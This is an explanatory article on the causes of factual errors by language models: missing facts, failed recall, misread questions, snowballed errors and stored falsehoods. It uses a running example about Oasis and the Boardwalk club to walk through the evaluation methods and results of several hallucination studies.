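# Why a language model gets a fact wrong: telling missing knowledge, failed recall, misread questions and snowballed errors apart

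## Four ways to reach a wrong answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its makers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. The trained model can answer questions about medicine or pop music, but some of its answers are false. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) argues for defining a hallucination narrowly, as a wrong answer that the model states with no sign of doubt.

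Hallucinations are easiest to study with closed-book questions, which the model must answer from what it learned in training, without documents or search. Even there, a wrong answer can have several causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

### One question, one wrong reply

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) asks why a model might wrongly answer the question "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The correct answer is Oasis, who first performed there, in Manchester, on 14 August 1991. Suppose a model replies "The Clash".

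The model may never have learned the answer. Its training text may have rarely or never mentioned Oasis and the Boardwalk together, or the model may be too small to have kept the connection. The answer should still be the name of a famous band, and The Clash is a plausible one. This is a missing fact, meaning one that isn't stored in the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

A model can also fail to produce a fact that its parameters hold, which is called an unretrieved fact. Calderon and colleagues point to the direction of the question as a cause. A biography of Oasis names the band before the venue, so training on it teaches the model to continue "Oasis played their first gig at" with "the Boardwalk". The question instead gives the venue and asks for the band. Researchers call the resulting failure the reversal curse, in which a model can say where Oasis first played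 but can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

A model misreads a question when it answers in a sense the user did not intend. Sheffield also had a nightclub called the Boardwalk, which closed in 2010. The Clash played their first gig there in 1976, when it was still the Black Swan. A model that takes the question to be about Sheffield gives a true answer to a question the user did not ask. The wording is partly at fault here, since adding "in Manchester" would have made the meaning clear. In other cases the wording is clear enough, but the reader slips. Kim and colleagues recall a classic example from psychology, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

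The fourth route, a snowballed error, requires a reply long enough for one error to lead to another. Suppose the model correctly places the Boardwalk in Manchester but then calls it a punk venue of the 1970s, when it actually opened in the mid-1980s. The Clash now fit the story better than Oasis, so the model may then name the wrong band. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), the source of the name, studied the reverse order, in which the wrong answer comes first and a false explanation follows. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could identify most of their own mistakes when the researchers presented the claims separately, so a false statement in a chain like this need not mark a gap in what the model knows.

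All four routes produce the same answer, "The Clash", which an answer key marks wrong. Calderon and colleagues note that accuracy scores cannot distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it could not recall. The model's confidence does not show which error occurred either. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found wrong answers given with high certainty to questions the model was capable of answering correctly. They count every answer that differs from the answer key as a hallucination. If a longer reply mentions Sheffield, a misreading looks likely, but the model may have produced "The Clash" first and then added "Sheffield" as a detail that goes with the name. How much weight the mention of Sheffield deserves depends on how the model writes.

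### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(reply | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

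Nothing in this procedure compares the text with the world. Cossio (2025) writes in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* that designers infer accuracy from good token prediction and do not make it the direct goal. The formula also shows that errors carry forward, because every token the software picks, true or false, becomes part of the input for the next.

There are several ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, changes the proportions by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose each name is a single token and a model gives The Clash 45%, Oasis 40% and the Stone Roses 15%. Greedy decoding returns "The Clash" every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 returns "Oasis" in about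 40 of 100 attempts. At a temperature of 0.5, The Clash rise to about 53% and the Stone Roses fall to about 6%. Someone who saw only the greedy answer might wrongly conclude that the model had never learned about Oasis.

A single reply is one draw from many possible ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for one date and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. Such scatter suggests that the model did not strongly favor any one answer. Consistent answers are harder to interpret, because a model can repeat the same falsehood every time. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, point out that detectors based on disagreement between samples miss errors that a model makes consistently.

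A model stores what it learned about Oasis as a tendency of its parameters to make certain tokens likely in certain contexts, not as a list of facts that anyone could look up. This is why it can produce a fact under one wording and not under another. Most of this knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction. In the later stages, together called post-training, developers train the model on example answers to instructions and on human judgements of its replies. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* that these stages are needed because pretraining teaches a model to complete text, whereas users want answers.

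The model's parameters are arranged in layers, and the tokens pass through one layer after another. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that represents it. The hidden state of "Boardwalk" starts out much the same in any sentence. Later layers add information from the text before it through an operation called attention. For each token, attention computes weights for that token and the ones before it, then adds information from their hidden states in proportion to the weights. The hidden state of the question's last token can therefore carry information about "band", "first gig" and "Boardwalk" together. The model uses the last layer's version of that hidden state to compute the probabilities for the first token of the answer.

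Researchers usually look for patterns in hidden states with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from them. They run the model on many questions, label each case (for example, by whether the answer was right), fit the classifier to part of the data and test it on the rest. Simhi and colleagues use linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and compare it with a threshold. If a probe works on new questions, the hidden states carry information about the label, but the model may not use that information when it answers. A probe for the cause of an error is also only as reliable as the labels it was trained on.

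### Why the older categories do not name a cause

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) sorts the hallucinations of programs that write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, and an extrinsic one adds material that a reader could not infer from it. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won a vote to become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A summary that described Khan as a former mayor contained an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that changed Goldsmith's first name to "Nigel" contained an extrinsic one. So did a summary that correctly added that the election was in 2016, because the scheme judges a summary only against the article, which did not give the year.

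Chat models often answer without a source document, so Huang and colleagues proposed a different division. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or makes claims that nobody can verify, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination conflicts with the user's instruction, the supplied context or the rest of the reply. For example, a user asks a model to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, and it replies that the capital is Paris.

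Under this division, "The Clash" is a factuality hallucination because the right answer is Oasis. The label is the same whether the model lacked the fact, failed to retrieve it, misread the question as being about Sheffield, or relied on its own false sentence about punk. Huang and colleagues trace factual contradictions to the way a model captures, stores and expresses knowledge, but they discuss causes separately from the labels, under data, training and inference.

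*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to identifying a cause by changing what a model's output is compared with. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic one as output inconsistent with the input. But extrinsic hallucinations still include both errors about facts that were missing from the training data and errors about facts that were in it. The benchmark separates these cases by using some questions from Wikipedia, which the researchers assume the models trained on, and others about things that do not exist. Nobody can apply that method afterwards to wrong answers to ordinary questions. The terms are still in use, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) again groups benchmarks into intrinsic and extrinsic.

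Müller and colleagues note that each category in these schemes depends on how the output relates to some reference, so the categories classify the text. They object that this leaves out the reader. It also leaves out how the model arrived at the error.

Cossio offers a partial defence, arguing that different types of hallucination often have different mechanisms, so the type can guide the remedy. Retrieved documents suit errors about the world, and consistency checks suit contradictions of the input. This is reasonable when the model is given a source, since missing knowledge is unlikely to make a summary contradict its own article. For closed-book questions the guidance mostly fails, because nearly every wrong answer counts as factual. If the model has taken the Boardwalk to be the Sheffield club, a search for the Sheffield club will only confirm The Clash as the answer. Researchers seem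 to notice this gap. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had published on hallucination, and 19 ranked the availability of knowledge, meaning whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it, as the most important dimension.

### A fifth cause, and mixtures

The four routes leave out cases where a model learned something false. Suppose a fan site mixed up the two clubs and reported that The Clash made their debut at the Boardwalk in Manchester, and other sites copied it. A model trained on those pages may repeat the claim. This is a stored falsehood, a wrong or outdated claim that the model learned as if it were true. Unlike a guess made when a fact is missing, it has support in the training text, so the model is likely to give the same answer under many wordings of the question. Simhi and colleagues group both cases under lack of knowledge. The benchmark *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues,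 2026) has separate sets of questions for wrong or outdated knowledge and for absent knowledge.

Whether an outdated answer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and that names Tokyo when asked for the most recent Summer Olympics. The answer became wrong after the 2024 Paris Games, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. It is a hallucination if the word means a wrong answer that the model states as fact, and its cause is a stored falsehood. The disagreement is only over the word, since both sides give the same account of what happened in the model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that training objectives would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

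These causes can combine. Suppose a user asks for a page on the opening night of the Boardwalk, meaning the Manchester club, which held its first live event on 15 December 1985. The model takes the name to mean the Sheffield venue, which began as a jazz club in the 1930s. Its training text may never have described that venue's opening night, so the model invents a bandleader. It then gives him a repertoire, a quarrel with the owner and a later career, each consistent with what it has already written. Most of the false sentences on the page are snowballed errors, but the first invention covers a missing fact, and the whole page rests on a misread name. Training on better records of Sheffield jazz would have made the page more accurate, but it would still have been about the wrong club.

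A tester can diagnose such a page by looking for the correction that would have prevented the other errors, which here is correcting how the model read the question. That may expose another cause, since the model may know no more about the Manchester opening than about the Sheffield one, so the tester has to look again after each correction. Some mixtures of causes have no clear first step. If the training text held both the true account of Oasis's debut and the false one about The Clash, the model has both a stored falsehood and an unretrieved fact, and the wording of the question may decide which name the model gives. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey that sorts causes by stage of development, similarly acknowledges that its categories are an abstraction and that hallucinations can spread from data through training to the moment of answering.

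### An order of work

To sort a wrong answer, the tester first checks whether the model has the fact by asking for it again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. Kim and colleagues call this re-elicitation. If "Oasis" turns up more often than chance would explain, the fact is not missing. If it never turns up, the tester cannot yet conclude that the fact is missing, because every rewording may have kept the ambiguous name "Boardwalk".

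The tester therefore checks next how the model read the question, and can do this by asking which club it has in mind or by naming the city. In a longer reply, the tester then finds the first false sentence, removes or corrects it, and lets the model continue from there. These checks need only the model's output. The tester examines hidden states after them, partly because outsiders can seldom obtain hidden states for commercial models, and partly because probes need labels that the earlier checks supply. Hidden states are most useful when the output leaves the cause of an error unclear, for instance when no wording of the question has brought out the fact.

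| Cause | What should turn "The Clash" into "Oasis" | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | A document or training that supplies the fact | A lucky guess looks like knowledge |
| Unretrieved fact | Another wording or more samples | Too few attempts make the fact look missing |
| Misread question | Naming the Manchester club | The extra word can also help recall |
| Snowballed error | Removing the false sentence and continuing | The model may favour the wrong name even without that sentence |
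| Stored falsehood | A correct document or corrective training | A steady answer looks like knowledge |

The right remedy depends on the cause of the error. Calderon and colleagues match missing facts with changes to pretraining, such as larger models or broader data, and recall failures with changes to post-training. Researchers often choose a remedy before testing for the cause. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. About 15% concluded that the model needed external knowledge. Most of those, 11% of the full set, had never checked whether a different phrasing, instruction or sampling setting would remove the error, so in some cases a new prompt might have been enough.

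## Testing whether the model can produce the fact

One wrong answer doesn't show whether the model could have given the right one. To find out, a tester asks again several times and counts the correct answers. The result depends on what the tester changes between attempts and how many correct answers they require to conclude that the model can produce the fact. Two groups of researchers have made these choices differently, and their methods can give opposite labels to the same question.

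### Six answers to the same question

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, repeat the question without rewording it. They call their procedure WACK, short for "Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge". For the Boardwalk question, it would run as follows:

1. The tester writes a prompt with three sample questions and their correct answers, followed by the Boardwalk question. The samples show the model what kind of answer to give.
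2. The model answers six times, once with greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Each answer can have at most five tokens.
3. A program searches each answer for the exact text in the answer key, here "Oasis".
4. If none of the six answers contains "Oasis", the fact counts as missing. If all six do, it counts as known. The researchers set aside everything in between.
5. The tester asks for each known fact again under a different prompt. A wrong answer at this point is an error on a known fact.

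In HACK, published a year later, Simhi and colleagues kept the first four steps and added more prompts for the fifth. Both papers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and Natural Questions, which consists of queries people typed into Google. The Llama results cover about 24,000 questions from TriviaQA and 23,000 from Natural Questions.

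| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Known (6 of 6 correct) | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| Middle range (1 to 5 correct) | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| Missing (0 of 6 correct) | 30.6% | 64.4% |
| Errors on known facts, realistic prompts | 5.21% | 10.59% |
| Errors on known facts, truthful prompts | 5.32% | 11.86% |
| Errors on known facts, persona prompts | 4.85% | 12.57% |
| Errors on known facts, Alice-Bob prompt | 6.18% | 13.91% |

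These models are small and date from 2024, so a leading model today would have different shares. The labels were fairly stable when the researchers varied the settings one at a time on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, changing the sample questions, the temperature, the number of answers and their length. For Llama, pairs of the eight resulting versions agreed on 93.6% of the labels on average. Removing the sample questions had the largest effect, lowering agreement to about 80%.

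Stable labels can still be wrong. All eight versions kept the wording of the question, so a fact that the model can produce only under another wording would look missing in all eight. The low temperature also makes less probable answers less likely to appear in the samples. Suppose a model gives the right name a probability of 10% and a wrong one 90%. At a temperature of 0.5, the right name's probability falls to about 1.2%, and none of the five samples contains it about 94% of the time, compared with about 59% at a temperature of 1.

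### Errors on facts the model knows

The prompts in the fifth step are mostly harmless. The truthful prompts tell the model to be accurate, for example "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." The persona prompts ask for help in the voice of some character, such as a bartender or a nervous grandmother. The realistic prompts are mostly ordinary requests for help and instructions of the kind a careful user might write. The Alice-Bob prompt is less innocent. It tells a story about a student who only needs to pass a test, and it contains deliberate typing errors. (The 2024 paper also seeded some prompts with wrong answers, a setting that belongs with snowballed errors.)

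All three models made errors on facts they knew under each of the four kinds of prompt in the table, with error rates from 3.7% to 13.9%. Llama named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the original test, but said the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". So a model that answers correctly six times out of six can still give the next user a wrong answer.

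The test for knowledge used three sample questions, but the later prompts used only one. Some of the errors may therefore come from the loss of two samples rather than from the new instruction. There is some reason to suspect this, because sample questions mattered more than any other setting in the stability check. A tester could separate the two effects by running the later prompts with the original three samples.

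Errors on known facts were also a minority of all errors. Under the truthful prompts, Llama made 842 errors on known TriviaQA facts, while 7,356 questions had the label "missing". If the model got nearly all of those wrong, about one in ten of its wrong answers was about a fact it had just produced six times. On Natural Questions, the same calculation gives about one in twenty.

### Any wording that works

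Kim and colleagues use a much looser standard. They give a model credit if the right answer appears even once under re-elicitation.

Their definitions start from a model, a question Q and its correct answer. The original prompt is c₀. The set V(Q) holds the other test conditions, which combine paraphrases of the question, changes of instruction and sampling settings. None of them may add a hint. The model's reply under condition c is r(c), and every reply is either correct, an expression of uncertainty or a committed wrong answer. If the reply to c₀ is correct, there is no error to sort. Otherwise the question gets exactly one of three labels, with c ranging over c₀ and everything in V(Q):

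- **Semantic illusion:** r(c) is correct for at least one c.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** r(c) is correct for no c, and expresses uncertainty for at least one c.
- **Confabulation:** r(c) is a committed wrong answer for every c.

Suppose the model first answers "The Clash". If it then answers "Oasis" when the tester asks which band made its live debut at the Boardwalk, the error is a semantic illusion. If it names a wrong band every time, the error is a confabulation. The word comes from medicine, where it means a false story that fills a gap in memory without intent to deceive.

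These labels describe behaviour, and each can cover several causes. A semantic illusion may be an unretrieved fact or a misread question that one of the paraphrases happened to clear up. Most missing facts should be labelled as confabulations or expressed uncertainty, and so should many stored falsehoods, which tend to survive rewording. A misreading can also survive rewording, because adding "in Manchester" would count as a hint.

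The researchers applied the scheme to Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, using questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with answers that are easy to check. The full test combined 30 paraphrases, three instructions that asked for a bare answer, and five decoding settings, for 450 combinations per question. A second version added a fourth instruction: "If uncertain, say: I don't know." With ten paraphrases, the wrong answers divided as follows.

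| Label | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

The invitation turned most confabulations into expressions of uncertainty, but it did little to bring out correct answers. The share of questions that the model never got right (the sum of the last two rows) fell only from 38% to 36%. The invitation mainly changed how the model responded when a fact was missing, so reporting only the confabulations would wrongly suggest that one sentence had eliminated almost all cases of missing facts.

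If no attempt is correct, a single "I don't know" among hundreds of attempts is enough to label the whole question uncertain. The model may still have answered "The Clash" to the original prompt without any sign of doubt. That reply fits Kim and colleagues' own definition of a hallucination, but the scheme doesn't count the question as one. A tester who wants to know what users see should record the first reply separately.

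Separating uncertainty from confident error still improves on common practice. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers and found that only 32 defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, while 36 counted any factual error. The rest defined it as text unfaithful to a source or inconsistent with itself. Of the 24 authors in the survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

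The audit found that 11% of papers called for outside knowledge without testing other prompts, but this figure includes only papers among the 31 that had passed two earlier filters, on definition and uncertainty. Across all 91 papers, the researchers coded 48 as needing new knowledge at least in part, and 41 of those as not having tested other prompts. The test may not apply to some of the 41, such as benchmarks, but skipping it still seems more common than the 11% suggests.

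### Why the two methods disagree

By the first method, about a tenth of Llama's errors on TriviaQA concerned known facts. By the second, 62% of errors were semantic illusions. The question sets differ, and the second figure also includes Gemma's errors, but most of the gap probably comes from the different definitions.

Kim and colleagues look for a prompt that corrects a wrong answer, whereas WACK starts with a fact that the model gets right every time and looks for a prompt that makes it answer wrongly. If both used the same first prompt with greedy decoding, no semantic illusion could count as known in WACK, because one of its six answers would already be wrong. It would fall into the middle range or, if the other five answers were also wrong, into the missing group.

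Calling a fact "missing" therefore claims more than WACK's evidence supports. Six failures under one wording show only that the fact is hard to get at under that wording, so someone deciding whether to buy more training data would want to try other wordings first. But a developer who wants to know which facts users can rely on learns more from six successes out of six than from one success in 450. Other tests are needed to find out whether a fact that never appears under any wording is still stored in the parameters.

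### How many paraphrases are enough

Running 450 attempts for every wrong answer takes a lot of computation, so Kim and colleagues tested how many paraphrases they needed for stable labels. They drew smaller sets from the pool of 30 paraphrases and compared the resulting labels with those from the full pool. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa reached about 0.8 at about ten paraphrases. The share of confabulations that turned into semantic illusions ranged from 18% to 24% across the set sizes and leveled off as the sets grew.

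Changing the sampling settings affected the labels less than the wording. Llama's replies were identical across settings only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend using about ten paraphrases with greedy decoding or a low temperature. They also ask testers to show, on their own data, how the labels change as they add paraphrases.

Agreement with the full pool doesn't mean that ten paraphrases find every fact the model can produce. How many they miss depends on how often a typical paraphrase works. For questions that already had the label "semantic illusion", the median share of variants that brought out the right answer was 0.17 for Gemma and 0.13 for Llama. Suppose each paraphrase recovers a held fact with probability 0.17, independently of the others. The chance that all ten miss is

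(1 − 0.17)¹⁰ = 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16.

About one such fact in six would then look missing. With Llama's figure of 0.13, it would be about one in four.

This calculation is probably too optimistic. The figure of 0.17 covers only questions for which at least one attempt succeeded, so it leaves out facts the model holds but never recovered. It is also a median, so half of the semantic illusions had a lower share. If only one of the 30 paraphrases works, a random sample of ten will miss it two times in three. Paraphrases also aren't independent, because they usually keep the same names. If a name causes the error, many paraphrases can fail together.

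More attempts can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but not the reverse, because a correct answer still counts even if later ones are wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the share of confabulations is an upper limit on the knowledge that prompting can't reach. That holds only if every correct answer reflects knowledge, which might not be the case if a paraphrase gives the answer away.

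A generative model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them for hints. They also compared the log-probability of the correct answer after a paraphrase and after the original question. The differences centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases didn't generally make the correct answer more likely. Individual paraphrases could still contain hints, and a single one that mentions Manchester could make a missing fact look like a semantic illusion. When only one wording succeeds, reading it can show whether it contains a hint.

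### Questions the model cannot have learned

With both methods, the tester infers that a fact is missing when the model fails to produce it. The tester can avoid this inference by asking questions whose answers could not have been in the training text.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, built a benchmark of 3,000 questions around this idea. It has 750 questions about people, places, organisations, concepts and works that don't exist, 750 about events after a model's training data ends, and 750 about true but obscure facts. The other 750 aren't closed-book, because each includes a document with the answer blacked out.

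An invented name may turn out to belong to someone, so the researchers recorded their checks that each invented thing didn't exist. A recent article may report an old fact, so for events they recorded when the claim became true separately from when the source appeared. They compared each claim with each model's training cutoff. DeepSeek V4's developer had not published an exact cutoff, so the researchers used 31 January 2026 as the latest plausible date.

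Even with these checks, the 14 models in the main analysis gave correct, unhedged answers to 4.8% of the questions about later events. Şenol and colleagues don't break this figure down. Some events are easy to predict, such as a favourite winning an election, and some correct answers may be luck. If a cutoff date is wrong, a model could also have seen a few of the facts in training. The denominator includes refusals, so the success rate on the questions the models tried to answer must have been higher.

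The figure for the obscure facts was 23.6%. A fact's rarity is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it, so a tester can't label a question just by judging that few people would know the answer.

Questions about invented names have no correct answer, so a model can't get them right by luck. But they test something slightly different from a missing fact, because there is no fact to miss. A model may also mistake a made-up club for a real one and answer about that, which is closer to misreading the question. When asked about later events, a model may give an outdated answer, which is a stored falsehood rather than a gap in its knowledge.

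Models differ greatly in how they respond when they can't know the answer. Across the benchmark, unqualified wrong answers made up about 11% of the replies from Claude 4.5 Haiku and 65% of those from GPT-4o mini. The true gap may be narrower, because two people who hand-coded a sample of 560 replies found smaller differences between models than the automatic labels had shown. Still, a tester can't estimate how many facts a model lacks by counting how often it declines to answer.

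This approach can't classify an ordinary wrong answer that a model has already given, but it can show how often the other two methods go wrong. A tester could run the six-answer test or the ten paraphrases on questions about later events. Barring errors in the dates, any fact then labelled "known" or a "semantic illusion" would be one the model had guessed.

### Lucky guesses

Guessing distorts the results most when one correct answer is enough to pass. Suppose a model doesn't know in which month Oasis first played the Boardwalk, and picks a month at random for each of ten paraphrases. The probability that it picks the correct month, August, at least once is 1 − (11/12)¹⁰, or about 58%, so more often than not the error would look like a semantic illusion. If the model guesses on a yes-or-no question, at least one correct answer in ten is almost certain.

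Kim and colleagues' prompt may also have encouraged guessing, since it asked the model for its "best guess" along with a confidence score. Semantic illusions with a success rate of 0.13 or 0.17 could include some questions where the model was only choosing among a few plausible answers.

Requiring six correct answers out of six rules out most lucky random guesses, but not a guess the model repeats every time. If a model answers "August" whenever it doesn't know a month, it will be right six times out of six about every event that took place in August, so those facts would all count as known.

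A tester can estimate the effect of guessing by asking matched questions with different answers. If the model also names Oasis in two of ten paraphrases about other Manchester clubs, two correct answers in ten for the Boardwalk are no evidence that it knows the fact. The same score is some evidence of knowledge if the model almost never names Oasis for the other clubs.

### Strict matching

Automatic grading can also reject a correct answer. One of the TriviaQA questions is how many pipers there are in "The Twelve Days of Christmas", and the answer in the key is "Eleven". Llama's answer, "12 pipers", was wrong, but a search for the word "Eleven" would also have rejected "11 pipers".

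To see how often this happens, Simhi and colleagues read 40 randomly chosen answers that the program had marked wrong and found one that was essentially correct. That suggests an error rate of about 2.5%, but with only 40 cases the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. An overly strict match can put a known fact in the missing group if it rejects all six answers, or in the middle range if it rejects only some. In the earlier paper, changing the prompt also produced a few correct answers for supposedly missing facts, which Simhi and colleagues attributed to wrong labels.

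### The questions left out

WACK and HACK drop the middle range, where the model gives between one and five correct answers. For Llama, this range holds only 3.4% of the questions in TriviaQA and 4.8% in Natural Questions, but that is many compared with the number of errors on known facts. On TriviaQA, the middle range has 816 questions, against 842 errors on known facts under the truthful prompts. On Natural Questions, the figures are 1,109 and 835.

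The researchers therefore left out about as many questions as they kept for studying errors the model makes despite knowing the answer. The model answers the omitted questions inconsistently, so one would expect them to include many facts that it has stored but fails to recall. A detector trained only on the two extremes may have an easier task than it would in use.

The Boardwalk example from the first section would usually fall in this gap. With probabilities of 45% for The Clash and 40% for Oasis, greedy decoding gives The Clash, so the six answers can't all be correct. At a temperature of 0.5, each of the five samples has about a 42% chance of being Oasis, and all five miss it only about 7% of the time. The question would therefore get no label more than 90% of the time.

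### Labels from another model

Labelling is slow, so reusing someone else's list of known and missing facts would save time. Simhi and colleagues measured how well such lists would transfer using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 0 when the sets share nothing and 1 when they are identical.

The similarity between two models' sets of known facts was around 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. If the two sets are the same size, a similarity of 0.64 means that they share about 78% of their facts. If a list of known facts made for one model were used for the other, more than a fifth of its entries would be wrong.

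Errors on known facts transfer between models much less well. Among questions that both models could answer, the similarity between their errors was 0.09 to 0.16. If the two models made equally many errors, each would share 17% to 28% of its errors with the other. The 2024 paper reported a wider range, 0.1 to 0.36, which included the prompts seeded with wrong answers.

HACK wrongly gives the denominator in this calculation as all the questions that both models know. On TriviaQA the models made errors on only about 4% to 6% of known facts, so that denominator would give a figure well below 0.09. The denominator seems to be the questions that at least one of the two models got wrong. With that denominator, errors that fell at random on 5% of the shared facts would give a similarity of about 0.03. The models do share some difficult questions, but not many.

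Labels don't transfer well even between prompts for the same model. When Simhi and colleagues compared the errors one model made under two kinds of prompt, the similarity was between 0.29 and 0.47. A list of errors on known facts is therefore reliable only for the model and prompt that produced it, so anyone using the list needs to know both.

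## Separating a fact never stored from one not recalled

A model may have stored a fact but fail to recall it however the question is worded. To find such facts, Calderon and colleagues show the model the Wikipedia passage where the fact appears, cut off just before the answer. Most models have probably seen the passage in training, so a model that stored the fact should be able to finish the sentence. If it can do that but can't answer a plain question about the same fact, the problem is recall.

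### Ten tasks for one fact

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten tasks for each. One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Glasgow band formed by three former members of Friends Again and the bassist Bobby Paterson.

Two of the tasks test whether the model has encoded the fact, meaning stored it in its parameters. In the first, the model continues the article's opening from the words "along with bassist". In the second, it reads the same passage and then answers a question asking for the bassist's name.

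Four closed-book questions test whether the model knows the fact. Two direct questions ask for the name that comes later in the article, here Paterson's, and two reverse questions name Paterson and ask for the band. Each direction has one question close to the article's wording and one in everyday language. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

The model responds to each task eight times at a temperature of 1. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marks each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or other, a label that includes refusals. If c responses are correct and i are incorrect, the grade for question q is

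g(q) = c / (c + i).

The model passes if the grade is above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it knows the fact only if it passes all four closed-book questions. Calderon and colleagues test encoding with thinking switched off, so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts. They test knowledge both with and without thinking, which gives five profiles:

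- **Direct recall:** the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** the model encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
- **Encoding failure:** the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model doesn't encode the fact but knows it with thinking. It may have inferred the answer, or the encoding tasks may have missed a stored fact.

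An encoding failure corresponds to a fact the model never stored, and a recall failure to one it stored but did not retrieve. The invented scores below show how the rules work.

| Task | Correct / incorrect / not counted | Grade | Grade with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the passage | 3 / 3 / 2 | 0.50 | – |
| Question after the passage | 7 / 1 / 0 | 0.88 | – |
| Direct, article's wording | 8 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
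| Direct, everyday wording | 6 / 2 / 0 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Reverse, article's wording | 5 / 3 / 0 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Reverse, everyday wording | 4 / 4 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The model fails the first task, because 0.50 isn't above the threshold, but passes the second, so it encodes the fact. Without thinking, it fails one of the four closed-book questions, so it doesn't count as knowing the fact. With thinking, it passes all four, so its profile is "recall with thinking". If thinking had left the last grade at 0.50, the profile would have been "recall failure", even though the model gave the right answer in 23 of its 32 closed-book attempts without thinking.

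### Results for 13 models

The table gives percentages of all facts, leaving out the few that the graders couldn't score.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded, not known without thinking | Encoded, not known even with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 25.8 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 24.0 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 31.1 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 46.1 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 35.5 | 17.6 |
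| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 33.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 39.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 29.9 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 42.7 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 40.2 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 40.2 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 32.5 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 13.5 | 13.0 |

Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all facts, which fell to 11% and 12% with thinking. (The paper's introduction gives the range without thinking as 25–33%, but the detailed results support 26–34%.) Of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro didn't know even with thinking, 87% were recall failures, compared with 13% for Gemma 3 1B.

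These rates apply to Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data. Models may have stored far fewer facts from a company's records or a local newspaper, so a tester shouldn't assume that errors on such material are also recall failures.

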